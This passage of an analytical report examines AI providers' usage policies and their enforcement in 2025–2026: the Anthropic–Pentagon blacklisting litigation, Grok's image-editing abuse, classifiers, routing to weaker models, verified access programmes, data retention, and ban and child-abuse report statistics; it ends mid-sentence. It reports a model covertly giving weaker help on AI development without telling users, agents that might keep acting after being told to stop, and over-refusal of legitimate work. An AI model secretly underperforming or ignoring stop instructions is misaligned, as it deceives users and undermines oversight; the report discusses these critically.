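| Risk it covers | An "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system | "Any person" may manipulate a product so as to deny its function, whatever the motive |
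| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising the government | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Lack of advance notice | Violated Anthropic's right to due process | Permissible because the matter was urgent, and harmless because Anthropic could respond later |
| Result | Struck down the designation, Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors | Left the designation in place |

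The first two rows explain much of the courts' disagreement. According to Bot Mutiny, the appeals court had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. The majority held that the broader law's definition of risk "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The different definitions cannot explain why the courts also disagreed about the Pentagon's motive. Lin relied on the statements by Trump and Hegseth and on Michael's friendly email. The majority concluded that the Pentagon would have excluded any company that refused the clause.

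They also gave different weight to Anthropic's lack of control over Claude once the Pentagon had it. Anthropic had shown that it could not access, alter or shut down a deployed model, and in San Francisco the government stopped arguing that it could. But the military will want newer models, and Anthropic trains those. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas saying at the May hearing that AI in three months would be "totally different from the AI of today". In the majority opinion, he wrote that the department could not use systems "trapped in amber". Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes his concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail.

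The risk from updates is the strongest part of the Pentagon's case, because a new model could well refuse a task that the last one performed. But every AI supplier poses that risk, and the government conceded before Lin that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The Pentagon and its cloud providers also test each new Claude model before approving it for use, and Lin found nothing in the department's records to explain why those tests would miss a problem. The risk seems a better reason to test models or keep a second supplier than to blacklist one company.

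Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, objects that this underestimates what a military needs from a supplier. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argued that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that a critical supplier creates uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason for the Pentagon to switch suppliers, which Lin agreed it was free to do and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it do.

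Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting from the D.C. Circuit's ruling, argued that the 2018 law covers intentional subversion and deception, not a contractor that openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes. Otherwise the Pentagon could threaten Anthropic's replacement with the same designation whenever that company refused a demand. If the majority's reading stands, a provider that wants to sell to the US military will have to consider whether it could lose much more than the military contract over a restriction.

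The designation under the 2018 law remains in force. After Lin's ruling, Michael said that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the court's ruling gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending in late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably grant it, because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

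The government meanwhile kept working with Anthropic. In April, while Lin's temporary order was in force, the National Security Agency and NASA began deploying Mythos, the company's new model with strong hacking abilities, according to news reports. Lin took this as further evidence that officials did not really regard Anthropic as a saboteur. The reported deployments also suggest that a provider has more room to refuse when its customer badly wants the product.

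### A ban that Anthropic could not enforce

Unlike the commercial version of Claude, Claude Gov had only a limited monitor, which recorded a risk score for each prompt. Anthropic could not see the scores or the prompts, and the monitor could not block anything. Lin called the military usage policy "a purely contractual limit". If an officer had used Claude to rank Americans by their political opinions, Anthropic would probably have found out only if somebody told it.

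This makes Claude Gov more like an open-weight model than an ordinary centralised service. Anthropic could withhold the next version, but it could not monitor how the Pentagon used the current one. Someone drafting a usage policy therefore can't assume that a rule is enforceable just because the model is proprietary. Enforcement also depends on whose computers run the model and who can read the logs.

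The ban could still have had some effect. A government lawyer could have cited it when advising against an operation, and a contractor might have obeyed it to protect its own business. The Pentagon evidently thought the wording mattered, since it was willing to lose a model whose capabilities Hegseth called "exquisite" rather than agree to it.

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon on the day of the break, accepting lawful use as the general standard. The two sides reportedly also agreed on a "safety layer". Amodei dismissed this layer as "safety theater" in a memo to employees that the press later published, though as the head of a rival company he was hardly neutral. Some OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief in support of Anthropic.

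In principle, a technical layer could constrain the Pentagon more than Anthropic's unenforceable ban did, because it can block requests. But it can only block what it can detect, and a request to match two lists of names looks the same whether the lists contain foreign soldiers or American protesters. The layer's value also depends on who can change its settings and whether OpenAI can see what it blocks. A contract that permits every lawful use gives OpenAI weaker grounds to object if the layer allows a lawful use that the company dislikes.

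Anthropic's refusal may not have prevented the use of AI for surveillance or autonomous weapons, because the Pentagon could turn to other suppliers. It did keep Anthropic from agreeing to those uses, and it brought the question before courts and the public. Both are reasonable aims for a usage policy, but achieving them does not show that the policy reduced surveillance or autonomous weapons.

### When outsiders want more refusals

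The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to refuse less. In disputes over sexual images and self-harm, people have mostly pressed providers to refuse more, and those people are often not the provider's customers.

In January 2026, users of the social network X had Grok, a model made by Elon Musk's company xAI, alter photographs of women to show them in bikinis or underwear. Some of the pictures showed children. xAI's acceptable use policy already prohibited pornographic depictions of real people and the sexualisation of children, but Grok carried out many of the requests and posted the results publicly. British and European regulators opened investigations. X first limited image generation on the network to paying subscribers, then announced that it had blocked Grok's account there from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing.

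A longer xAI policy would have done little for the women in the photographs, because the product carried out requests that the policy could already be read to forbid. Charging for a feature reduces the number of people who can abuse it and makes them easier to identify, but a subscriber can still use it to undress a colleague in a photograph. The later block applied to subscribers too. It was also broader than a ban on pornography, so it would stop a swimwear company from editing a picture of a model who had agreed to it. A provider can more easily accept blocking such edits when its AI can't check whether the person in a photograph has consented.

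OpenAI, meanwhile, was considering whether to refuse less. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that ChatGPT would allow erotica for age-verified adults starting that December, but the company then postponed the feature. The plan raises a different problem from Grok's images because a written love scene between two invented adults involves no real person whose consent is needed. The main risk is that children get access to it. OpenAI's usage policy already leaves room for such scenes, so the company needs a reliable way to estimate users' ages more than a new definition of sexual content.

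Florida and eight other US states sued OpenAI in 2026 over self-harm and the protection of minors. These disputes, too, are more about how ChatGPT behaves with a vulnerable person than about the written ban on facilitating suicide. The ban is addressed to users, so it gives little protection to a 15-year-old who is asking for help and has never read it. OpenAI's work with clinicians on warning signs is more relevant to such a user.

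Lawsuits like these could push a provider to refuse too much. A family can sue over a reply that encouraged a suicide, but somebody who wanted to talk about a dead brother and received only a hotline number is unlikely to sue. A provider that learned only from its lawsuits would hear about harmful replies far more often than about unhelpful refusals. It would need other evidence to notice those refusals, such as reviews of conversations that ended after one.

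### The disputes nobody hears about

The court record of the Pentagon dispute also includes a smaller disagreement. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the government and its own partners to make the model usable for the agency's work. Nothing in the record suggests that the CDC considered the refusals malicious or was unhappy with the solution.

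This was an over-refusal that affected a government agency, and the two sides fixed it without a public dispute. The Pentagon's lawyers later cited it repeatedly as a reason to distrust Anthropic. It may be the more useful case for someone drafting a usage policy, because a hospital or a university laboratory is much more likely to have the CDC's problem than the Pentagon's.

Disputes tend to reach the news when neither side will give way, when one of them gains from publicity, or when the harm is visible to outsiders. Journalists and regulators could see Grok's pictures because they appeared on a public network, but they can't see a private chat unless the user or a relative shares it. Even in the Pentagon's case, the restrictions that Anthropic agreed to drop attracted far less attention than the two it kept, on surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon had asked Anthropic to remove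 all of its restrictions, but someone who judged from the headlines would conclude that military customers object only to those two.

A provider could correct for this by recording every request for an exception, including those it grants and those the customer abandons. If 40 hospitals had asked for and received the same exception, the rule would probably need rewriting, even if none had complained in public.

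## How providers enforce their rules

The refusals at the CDC interrupted people in the middle of their work, but a customer can also run into a provider's rules while signing up, or weeks later, when an investigator closes the account. Providers enforce their rules in several stages because they know little about a request when it arrives and learn more from what the same customer does next. Anthropic and OpenAI describe these stages in help pages, data-handling rules and the transparency reports that the EU's Digital Services Act requires. They explain in detail what each safeguard is for but say much less about how often it makes mistakes.

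### Before the first message

Claude.ai users must be at least 18. When Anthropic detects signs that a user may be younger, it disables the account and lets the user verify their age through Yoti, an outside company. An adult mistaken for a teenager loses access until they prove their age. Checking everyone at sign-up would catch more children, but millions of adults would have to hand over identity details even to ask everyday questions.

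Anthropic's listed reasons for banning an account include repeated violations of its usage policy and creating the account from an unsupported location. A student who signs up from such a location and asks only about algebra can be banned, so a ban doesn't show that the user asked for anything harmful.

### While the model answers

If the account is in order, the message goes to a model that its developer has trained to decline some requests. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes training Claude on its constitution, with people reviewing its responses during the process. A trained model can consider context and answer a distressed user with care instead of just stopping. But changing what it declines may require retraining it, which can affect its other answers.

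Classifiers are easier to change than the main model because they are separate from it. For some of its classifiers, Anthropic writes rules in ordinary language, generates artificial examples from them and trains the classifier on those examples. Newer versions also examine the main model's internal activity.

Providers enforce a usage policy through a second, more detailed set of rules. For example, Anthropic's policy bans biological weapons in a few lines, but someone still has to decide whether a classifier should block a question about how a vaccine is made.

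Anthropic compares the hashes of uploaded images, which are short codes computed from the files, with those of known child sexual abuse images. This method can find only images already identified, so Anthropic also runs a classifier on Claude.ai to detect new ones. Hash matching produced most of the company's reports to NCMEC in the first half of 2026, according to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting*. Anthropic and its search supplier also block web addresses that lead to child sexual abuse material. OpenAI scans images and files that customers send through its API.

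### Requests passed to a weaker model

A provider can also pass a flagged request to another model. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model with strong hacking and biology skills. It arranged for an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, to answer requests flagged for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or attempted distillation. Anthropic reported that the switch happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

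Suppose a woman who tests hospital software asks Fable 5 to show that a flaw in a booking system can be exploited. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, Claude reruns her request on an Opus model, shows a notice that the model has changed, and labels the answer with the model that wrote it. The conversation stays on Opus until she switches back. She can also turn off automatic switching, and a flagged request then pauses the conversation. If Opus blocks the request too, she can apply for verified access.

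The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories. A document that the user attached but never read closely can therefore trigger a switch, even if the user's question is harmless.

Business customers on the API have to set up switching themselves. Until they do, a flagged request returns only a stop reason, and an app that isn't built to handle this may show its users nothing useful. Anthropic also charges for some requests that it blocks before Claude writes anything, including those its biology classifier blocks by mistake. It says that charging discourages coordinated attacks on the safeguards, and that false alarms are rarest in the categories where it charges.

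*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Anthropic deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, because building a more precise classifier first would have delayed the release by weeks or months. In August, the company rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from experts and retrained it. Biology-related switches to Opus fell by about 85% in the company's tests. Fable 5 could then help with most questions about symptoms, laboratory results and schoolwork, while virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus. The 85% figure does not measure what share of the remaining switches are mistakes.

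Routing makes a broad filter easier to tolerate, because the student who asks about photosynthesis still gets a good answer. It also lets a provider match the filter to what the model can do. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic expected the classifiers on a later model, Opus 5, to intervene about 85% less often than those on Fable 5. Opus 5 is allowed to look for flaws in source code but not to write exploits for them. The same usage policy covers both models, so a customer can't tell from the policy alone which requests will get through.

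### The limit that users could not see

In one paragraph of Fable 5's 319-page system card, the document that describes a model's safety tests, Anthropic disclosed that the launch version would give weaker help with cutting-edge AI development without telling the user. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that the company expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. The switches for cybersecurity and biology, in contrast, were visible from the start.

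Researchers objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the company "anti-science". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that the policy of "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolies. The 0.03% figure did little to reassure them, because nearly all of the affected requests presumably came from people in their field.

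Secretly weakening an answer could do more damage than refusing to give one. An engineer whose request Claude openly declines can use another tool. If she unknowingly gets a weakened answer, she may abandon a good idea or build on bad code. Secrecy might make it harder for a determined rule-breaker to learn where the limit is, but it also hides false alarms from the people best placed to report them.

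Anthropic reversed the decision the day after the launch. "We made the wrong tradeoff, and we apologize", a spokesperson told Goldman. In *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that Anthropic would send flagged requests to Opus 4.8, tell users about the switch, and give API customers a reason. Anthropic's help page now lists a narrow set of AI development tasks, such as designing AI chips, among the subjects that cause a visible switch.

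Anthropic kept the restriction in place. It told Quiroz-Gutierrez that its terms prohibit customers from using the model to create competing AI systems, and that it doesn't want foreign adversaries to erode the American lead in chips and software. Showing users a notice doesn't address the objection raised by Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast.ai. He argued that Anthropic was using its best model for frontier AI research while hindering everybody else, which would increase the imbalance of power.

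Visible switching also makes it harder for outsiders to test a model. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because the classifiers refused some test prompts or sent them to Opus 4.8. A score for Fable 5 may therefore partly reflect Opus 4.8's answers.

### Why one flag is not enough

Because violations are rare, most of a classifier's flags are false alarms, which limits what a provider can do with a single flag. Suppose a service receives 2.5 billion messages a day, close to ChatGPT's volume in mid-2025, and one message in 100,000 breaks the rules. Suppose also that its classifier catches 99% of these violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of all other messages. These error rates are illustrative.

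Of the 25,000 violations, the classifier flags 24,750. It also flags 0.1% of the other 2,499,975,000 messages, or about 2.5 million. The share of flags that are correct is

24,750 / (24,750 + 2,499,975) ≈ 1%.

A provider that banned people based on one flag would therefore be wrong about 99 times out of 100. It also could not have people check every flag first. At two minutes each, checking 2.52 million flags a day would take about 84,000 hours, or a full working day for more than 10,000 reviewers.

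Another automated check could look only at the flagged messages but take more context into account. If it confirmed 95% of the real violations and wrongly confirmed 1% of the false alarms, about 23,500 real violations and 25,000 false alarms would remain, so nearly half of the flags would be correct. Reading them would take about 200 people. However, the extra check would discard about 1,240 real violations that the original classifier had caught.

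The improvement would probably be smaller in practice, because similar classifiers tend to make similar mistakes. If one misclassifies a nurse's question about overdoses, the other may well do so too.

False alarms also accumulate for each user. At ChatGPT's mid-2025 average of 26 messages a week, a user sends 1,352 in a year. If the classifier's errors fell at random, the chance that it would wrongly flag at least one of them is

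1 − 0.999¹³⁵² ≈ 74%.

False flags cluster among people whose work resembles misuse, such as security testers and toxicologists. Fewer users would therefore get a false flag than if errors were spread evenly, but some would get dozens. A rule that bans anyone with three flags in a month would affect these people most.

The response to a flag should depend on how much evidence the provider has. Passing a message to a weaker model does little harm to an innocent user, so limited evidence is enough. Closing an account can cut a person off from years of work or shut down a company's product, so it requires much better evidence.

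### Patterns, investigators and penalties

Providers can't detect some violations from a single message. A request to translate an invoice looks harmless on its own, but not when the same customer has translated 400 invoices from companies that don't exist. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that detecting the most sophisticated misuse requires storing data and comparing it across time and accounts. It gives the example of stolen business credentials, where each request comes from a legitimate account and only a change in the account's behaviour suggests that somebody else is using it.

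OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) makes much the same case and adds a risk from the AI itself. An agent might keep acting after its user has told it to stop, which a filter could miss if it looked at each step separately.

People handle what automated review can't. Anthropic's Threat Intelligence team compares patterns of use with outside information about known threats and looks for connections between accounts. Other staff monitor public forums. After a publicly reported act of violence or terrorism, Anthropic checks whether Claude produced anything harmful connected with it.

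Anthropic's penalties range from a warning to closing the account. According to a 2025 version of one of its help pages, Anthropic warned API customers when violations across their whole account reached certain thresholds. If 0.1% of harmless messages were wrongly flagged, a business that sent ten million of them a day would get 10,000 false flags. A fixed limit of 100 flags would catch every large customer, so the threshold would have to depend on message volume.

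Some interventions are meant to protect people rather than punish users. Anthropic directs users who show signs of sexual interest in children to anonymous helplines, hoping to prevent abuse. It also alerts the authorities when a child may be at imminent risk of sexual abuse.

Banned users can appeal to Anthropic, but they have to log in with the banned account to reach the form, and the company warns that replies are slower than usual. EU law gives users further rights. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* describes an internal complaints procedure for some moderation decisions and mentions settling disputes out of court.

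The same letter shows how much the reported figures depend on the form companies must fill in. OpenAI counts a warning as a suspension of service. If it removes a piece of content and also closes the account, it counts two actions. The company received no orders from EU governments under the relevant article in 2025, so the actions in its report came from its own monitoring or from complaints by users and outside organisations.

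### Access for people who prove who they are

Someone who tests hospital software can have a legitimate reason to write an exploit, but nothing in the request proves it. Verified access is meant for people in this position. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported in April that OpenAI was putting less emphasis on restricting what models can do and more on checking who uses the most sensitive abilities. OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a more permissive model for vetted users, and planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams.

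Anthropic replaced its single level of access with three on 6 October 2026. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the terms:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Authorised attacks on systems to test them, writing exploits | Authorised testing of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
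| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
| Approved users | No default limit for organisations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None; Anthropic reviews applications with the US government |

A tester who works alone can get only Defense Access, which doesn't cover full penetration tests. She would need to show a government ID and may have to take a live selfie. A small firm without a recognised accreditation can apply for Red Team Access if it has been registered for at least a year, employs two testers with suitable certificates, and can show a recent piece of work or a client reference.

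The hospital is a client, so the firm also needs separate approval for client work. Under the "managed service" option, the firm's own staff use Claude, and the hospital receives only a report that those staff have reviewed. Anthropic doesn't yet approve products that let a security firm's customers prompt the model themselves, because it would be verifying the firm but not the people using the model.

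Applicants for every level must protect their accounts with multi-factor authentication and replace their API keys at least every seven days. Verified accounts are more attractive to thieves because they have looser filters. No level allows extortion, mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks or any request with a stated malicious intent. Anthropic has good reason to require most participants to let it retain their data, because verification confirms who someone is and what their employer does, but not what they intend when they make a given request.

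Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that these programmes now give the companies a say in which defenders can use the best tools. A new security firm may lose contracts to an older rival because it hasn't existed long enough to qualify. Anthropic lets rejected applicants apply again after seven days, but it can also narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. A drafter could reduce the risk of unfairness by publishing the criteria, as Anthropic largely does, and by having appeals heard by someone outside the team that made the decision.

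Access for biologists has developed more slowly. When Anthropic expanded its support for scientists in August 2026, biologists and chemists were still limited to Opus models. The company was working with the US government on an access programme and had enrolled its first participants. It has since introduced a Life Sciences Verification Program with looser biology safeguards. OpenAI's Life Science Research Special Access Program is open only to selected institutions that have service agreements with the company, and OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls. An independent scientist cannot join it, although an independent security researcher can join Anthropic's cyber programme. The stricter approach makes some sense if the worst misuse of biology could kill many people, but it also favours established laboratories.

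### Who keeps and reads the chats

A provider can't look for patterns in conversations it has deleted. By default, OpenAI keeps logs of API use for up to 30 days to detect abuse. Approved customers can choose zero data retention, under which OpenAI doesn't keep prompts or replies after processing them. Hospitals, banks and law firms often want this because they have promised confidentiality to other people. Even under zero data retention, OpenAI keeps images that may show child sexual abuse so that it can review them manually.

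With Fable 5, Anthropic made 30-day data retention compulsory, even for businesses that had zero retention on other models. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that by default no employee can read the stored conversations. Approved reviewers can open one in limited cases, for example after an automated flag, and a log they can't alter records each time they do. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless a system has flagged it or the law requires keeping it.

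The error rate therefore affects privacy as well as refusals. In the illustrative calculation, about 99% of flagged messages broke no rule, so if a provider kept flagged messages longer or let staff read them, nearly all the people who lost some privacy would have done nothing wrong. Many of them would have written about private matters, such as an overdose or an abusive partner. A policy can limit the loss of privacy by requiring a second automated check before anyone reads a message and by setting a deadline for deleting mistaken flags.

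Many regulated businesses found it hard to use a model with compulsory data retention. On 19 August OpenAI announced Private Safety Processing, which is meant to find patterns across conversations without showing the conversations to its staff. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted it with Anthropic's retention requirement. Anthropic then announced its own alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it had designed with more than 100 customers.

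| Arrangement | Where the conversations are kept | Who learns of a flag |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API by default | With OpenAI, for up to 30 days | OpenAI |
| Private Safety Processing | In storage the customer controls, or with OpenAI under the customer's encryption keys | The customer in full; OpenAI only the category and severity |
| Anthropic's 30-day rule for its most capable models | With Anthropic or the cloud company that hosts the model | Anthropic |
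| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | In the customer's own cloud account, if it chooses | The customer |

Under its system, OpenAI can use the limited signal to decide whether to act against an account, and the customer can share the conversation to contest the decision. OpenAI will sometimes have to judge a case on little more than a label such as "cyber, severe", and a business with a good explanation may have to give up some confidentiality to prove it.

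Anthropic's alternative leaves more of the enforcement to the customer. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that a company's own security staff will now have to review the alerts. This seems reasonable for a bank, since the most likely culprits are a dishonest employee or a thief with a stolen password, and the bank wants to catch both. It would work badly for a company whose managers were breaking the rules, because the warning would go to them.

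Anthropic also let eligible customers use Fable 5 with zero retention until the new system was ready. In the same announcement, it argued that checking each interaction separately and discarding the data was not enough. Large, well-known customers may pose a low enough risk to justify the exception. Still, the exception shows that a provider can waive a safeguard it considers necessary when important customers object.

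### Apps that other companies build

Many people use Claude or GPT through another company's app without agreeing to a contract with Anthropic or OpenAI. Their safeguards depend on how that app accesses the model. Anthropic's hash matching, for instance, covers its own services, while the cloud companies that offer Claude run their own screening.

OpenAI makes customers who use zero retention, or a similar option that limits monitoring, responsible for ensuring that their users follow its policies. A large bank has a department for this, but a companion app might have 200,000 users and three employees, none of whom has ever investigated abuse. With zero retention and no pattern checks, OpenAI's filters would still examine each message, but nobody at OpenAI could look back and see that one user had spent a month trying to groom children. The app's staff could see this only if they kept records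 and checked them.

OpenAI can take back some of this responsibility. It reserves the right to withdraw a customer's zero retention on particular models when it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks, and its staff may then read flagged conversations. It must first notify the customer in writing. This protects an honest business from secret monitoring, but a business under suspicion also learns from the notice that an investigation has begun.

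## What published counts of bans, appeals and reports show

The public sees only totals, though a customer who loses an account may learn why. Anthropic (2025) began publishing half-yearly counts of account bans, appeals and reversed bans when it opened its Transparency Hub in February 2025. OpenAI's equivalent page, *Trust & transparency*, gives none of these figures. Both companies publish how often they report suspected child sexual abuse to NCMEC, and both fill in tables under the EU's Digital Services Act.

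### Four half-years of bans

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Appeals as a share of bans | Reversals as a share of appeals | Reversals as a share of bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% | 0.12% |
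| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% | 0.37% |

Anthropic's reported bans fell by 37% from late 2024 to the next six months, although Claude was presumably gaining users. Bans then doubled, and in early 2026 they rose nearly eightfold, to about 63,000 a day.

Appeals rose by almost the same factor as bans in 2026, but reversals rose 25-fold. If Anthropic had reversed the same share of bans on appeal as it did in late 2025, about 13,000 users would have got their accounts back instead of 42,000.

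### Why neither ratio is an error rate

It is tempting to conclude that Anthropic wrongly bans 0.37% of the users it bans, or else 10.6%. To see what the figures allow, let e be the share of bans that are mistakes, a the chance that a wrongly banned user appeals, and s the chance that the appeal succeeds. If Anthropic never reinstates anyone who really broke the rules, then

reversals / bans = e × a × s.

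Anthropic's figures give only the left-hand side. The number of mistakes depends heavily on what one assumes about the rest:

| Wrongly banned users who appeal | Share of their appeals that succeed | Mistaken bans, January–June 2026 | Share of all bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | All | 42,000 | 0.37% |
| 50% | 80% | 105,000 | 0.9% |
| 10% | 50% | 840,000 | 7.4% |
| 3.5% | All | 1.2 million | 10.6% |

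The top row is a minimum, because it assumes that every wrongly banned user appealed and won. Many surely didn't appeal, because someone who used a free account twice to plan a holiday can open another one or switch to ChatGPT.

In the bottom row, wrongly banned users appeal as often as other banned users, and reviewers always decide correctly. The share of successful appeals equals the share of mistaken bans only under these conditions. An innocent person probably has more reason to appeal than a fraudster, which would make 10.6% too high an estimate of mistaken bans. But a fraudster with 500 accounts might appeal every ban automatically, which would have the opposite effect.

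Anthropic may also reinstate people who did break a rule, for example after a minor first offence. Some of the appeals it received in early 2026 must have concerned bans from 2025, so the two columns don't cover quite the same people.

The jump from 3.3% to 10.6% may be due to a new detector making more mistakes, reviewers becoming more lenient, or more innocent users appealing. Anthropic could distinguish these causes by sorting the reversals by the rule and detector behind each ban, which outsiders can't do.

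### What could explain 11.4 million bans

Anthropic hasn't said why the number rose so much. Growth must account for some of it, but the company doesn't publish how many accounts it has. Revenue gives only a very rough idea, since free users bring in nothing and a business can spend ten times as much without opening a second account. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026) reports figures from the company's filing for a stock market listing, which imply revenue of about $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.38 billion. If fourth-quarter revenue was at least as high, revenue grew less than sixfold from the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, while bans grew nearly eightfold.

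Automated sign-ups could account for much of the total number of banned accounts, since one person with a script can open thousands. Anthropic told investors that some users may return through replacement accounts, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026). This suggests that the total can count the same person more than once, but it doesn't show how often that happens.

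Anthropic also bans people for using Claude from places it doesn't serve. In its note on the figures for early 2025, it mentioned only bans for breaching the usage policy. Six months later it added bans under its terms of service and its Supported Region Policy, but didn't say whether the earlier totals had left these out. The new wording came with the 1.45 million figure, so even if Anthropic began counting more kinds of bans then, that would not explain the much larger jump that followed. Stricter enforcement of the region rules in 2026 might explain it.

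Anthropic has confirmed only one cause, better detection, and only for a later period. It told investors that it had expanded its systems for finding and restricting rule-breakers in August and September 2026, which could raise the next total.

Misuse may also have grown. Anthropic's published investigations can't show whether it has, because the company's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes its cases as the most notable and novel ones, not as typical misuse.

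According to the filing, customers whom Anthropic identified as breaking its usage policies or commercial terms brought in an estimated 5% to 7% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion out of $33.2 billion. This estimate is in some ways more useful than the number of bans because, unlike that number, it is a share of a total. It also gives more weight to a company that sends a billion requests than to a free account that never sent one.

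Anthropic's revenue estimate doesn't measure harm. A firm that resells access without permission breaks the commercial terms even if its users only want help with spreadsheets. The estimate also covers the customers' revenue until Anthropic restricted them, which may include plenty of permitted use. Anthropic didn't name the customers or break the figure down by rule, and the company warned that the estimate may change as it discovers more violations.

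The estimate does show that enforcement can be expensive for a provider. Anthropic warned that stricter enforcement could slow its growth. A company in that position has a financial reason to be patient with large customers, so a count made up mostly of free accounts would show little about how strictly it treats paying customers.

### Reports of child sexual abuse

Companies send their reports to NCMEC's CyberTipline, which makes them available to the police. US law requires companies to report suspected abuse material once they become aware of it, so a company that searches harder has more to report.

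| January–June | OpenAI's reports to NCMEC | Pieces of content | Pieces per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 947 | 3,252 | 3.4 |
| 2025 | 75,027 | 74,559 | 1.0 |
| 2026 | 126,597 | 126,226 | 1.0 |

The 2024 figures come from Ars Technica's *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*, which adds that "content" includes requests for abuse material as well as uploads. Between 2024 and 2025, reports rose 79-fold, but pieces of content rose only 23-fold. OpenAI seems to have gone from bundling several pieces into each report to filing roughly one report per piece. If so, much of the increase in reports comes from a change in how OpenAI files them, although a 23-fold increase in content is still very large.

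Neither column gives the number of offenders or distinct images. OpenAI says it may file several reports about one user, or about one image that appears in different accounts. It also counts the supplements it sends when it has more information about an egregious case. If ten users upload the same photograph, OpenAI could file ten reports and count ten pieces of content. Fewer than half of the images that companies sent to the CyberTipline in 2025 were unique, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*.

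Anthropic reported 421 pieces of content in the second half of 2024, 613 in the first half of 2025 and 5,005 in the second half of 2025. For the first half of 2026 it counted reports instead of pieces of content, and gave a figure of 15,079. The growth between the last two figures can't be calculated without knowing how many pieces each report contained. Anthropic also changed how it searched during 2025. Its notes for the first half of that year mention only matching against known images, and its notes for the second half add classifiers.

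Of the 15,079 reports, 12,614 (84%) came from matching uploads against known abuse images. Another 2,018 came from the classifier for new material, and 193 concerned grooming, enticement, trafficking or an imminent risk to a child. The remaining 254 reports are unexplained. The matches are evidence that people uploaded existing abuse images to Claude, not that Claude produced any.

Even if each of the 15,079 reports had led to the closure of a different account, those closures would make up only 0.13% of Anthropic's bans in that period. OpenAI filed about eight times as many reports as Anthropic, but ChatGPT has far more users and OpenAI searches different products, so the counts don't show that ChatGPT is eight times as dangerous.

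### How 380,000 reports misled people

In July 2025 the *New York Times* reported, under a headline about AI-generated images flooding the internet, that NCMEC had received 485,000 reports of AI-related abuse material in six months, compared with 67,000 in all of 2024. Amazon had filed 380,000 of the reports. Bloomberg found in January 2026 that these were apparent matches with known abuse images, which Amazon had detected by scanning the data it used to train its models, and that none concerned AI-generated material.

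NCMEC's reporting form has a single checkbox labelled "Generative AI". Pfefferkorn, who studies online abuse at Stanford, points out in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that companies tick it for different things, including an old photograph in training data, a new AI-generated image, and a text prompt asking for one. Amazon had also set its scanner to accept loose matches, which it said produced "a high percentage of false positives", so many of the files may not have shown abuse. Pfefferkorn blames Amazon for filing reports without useful details and NCMEC for an ambiguous form.

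NCMEC's figures for the whole of 2025 have the same problem on a larger scale. It received 1.5 million reports with some link to generative AI, and 1.1 million came from Amazon. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) sorts most of the others:

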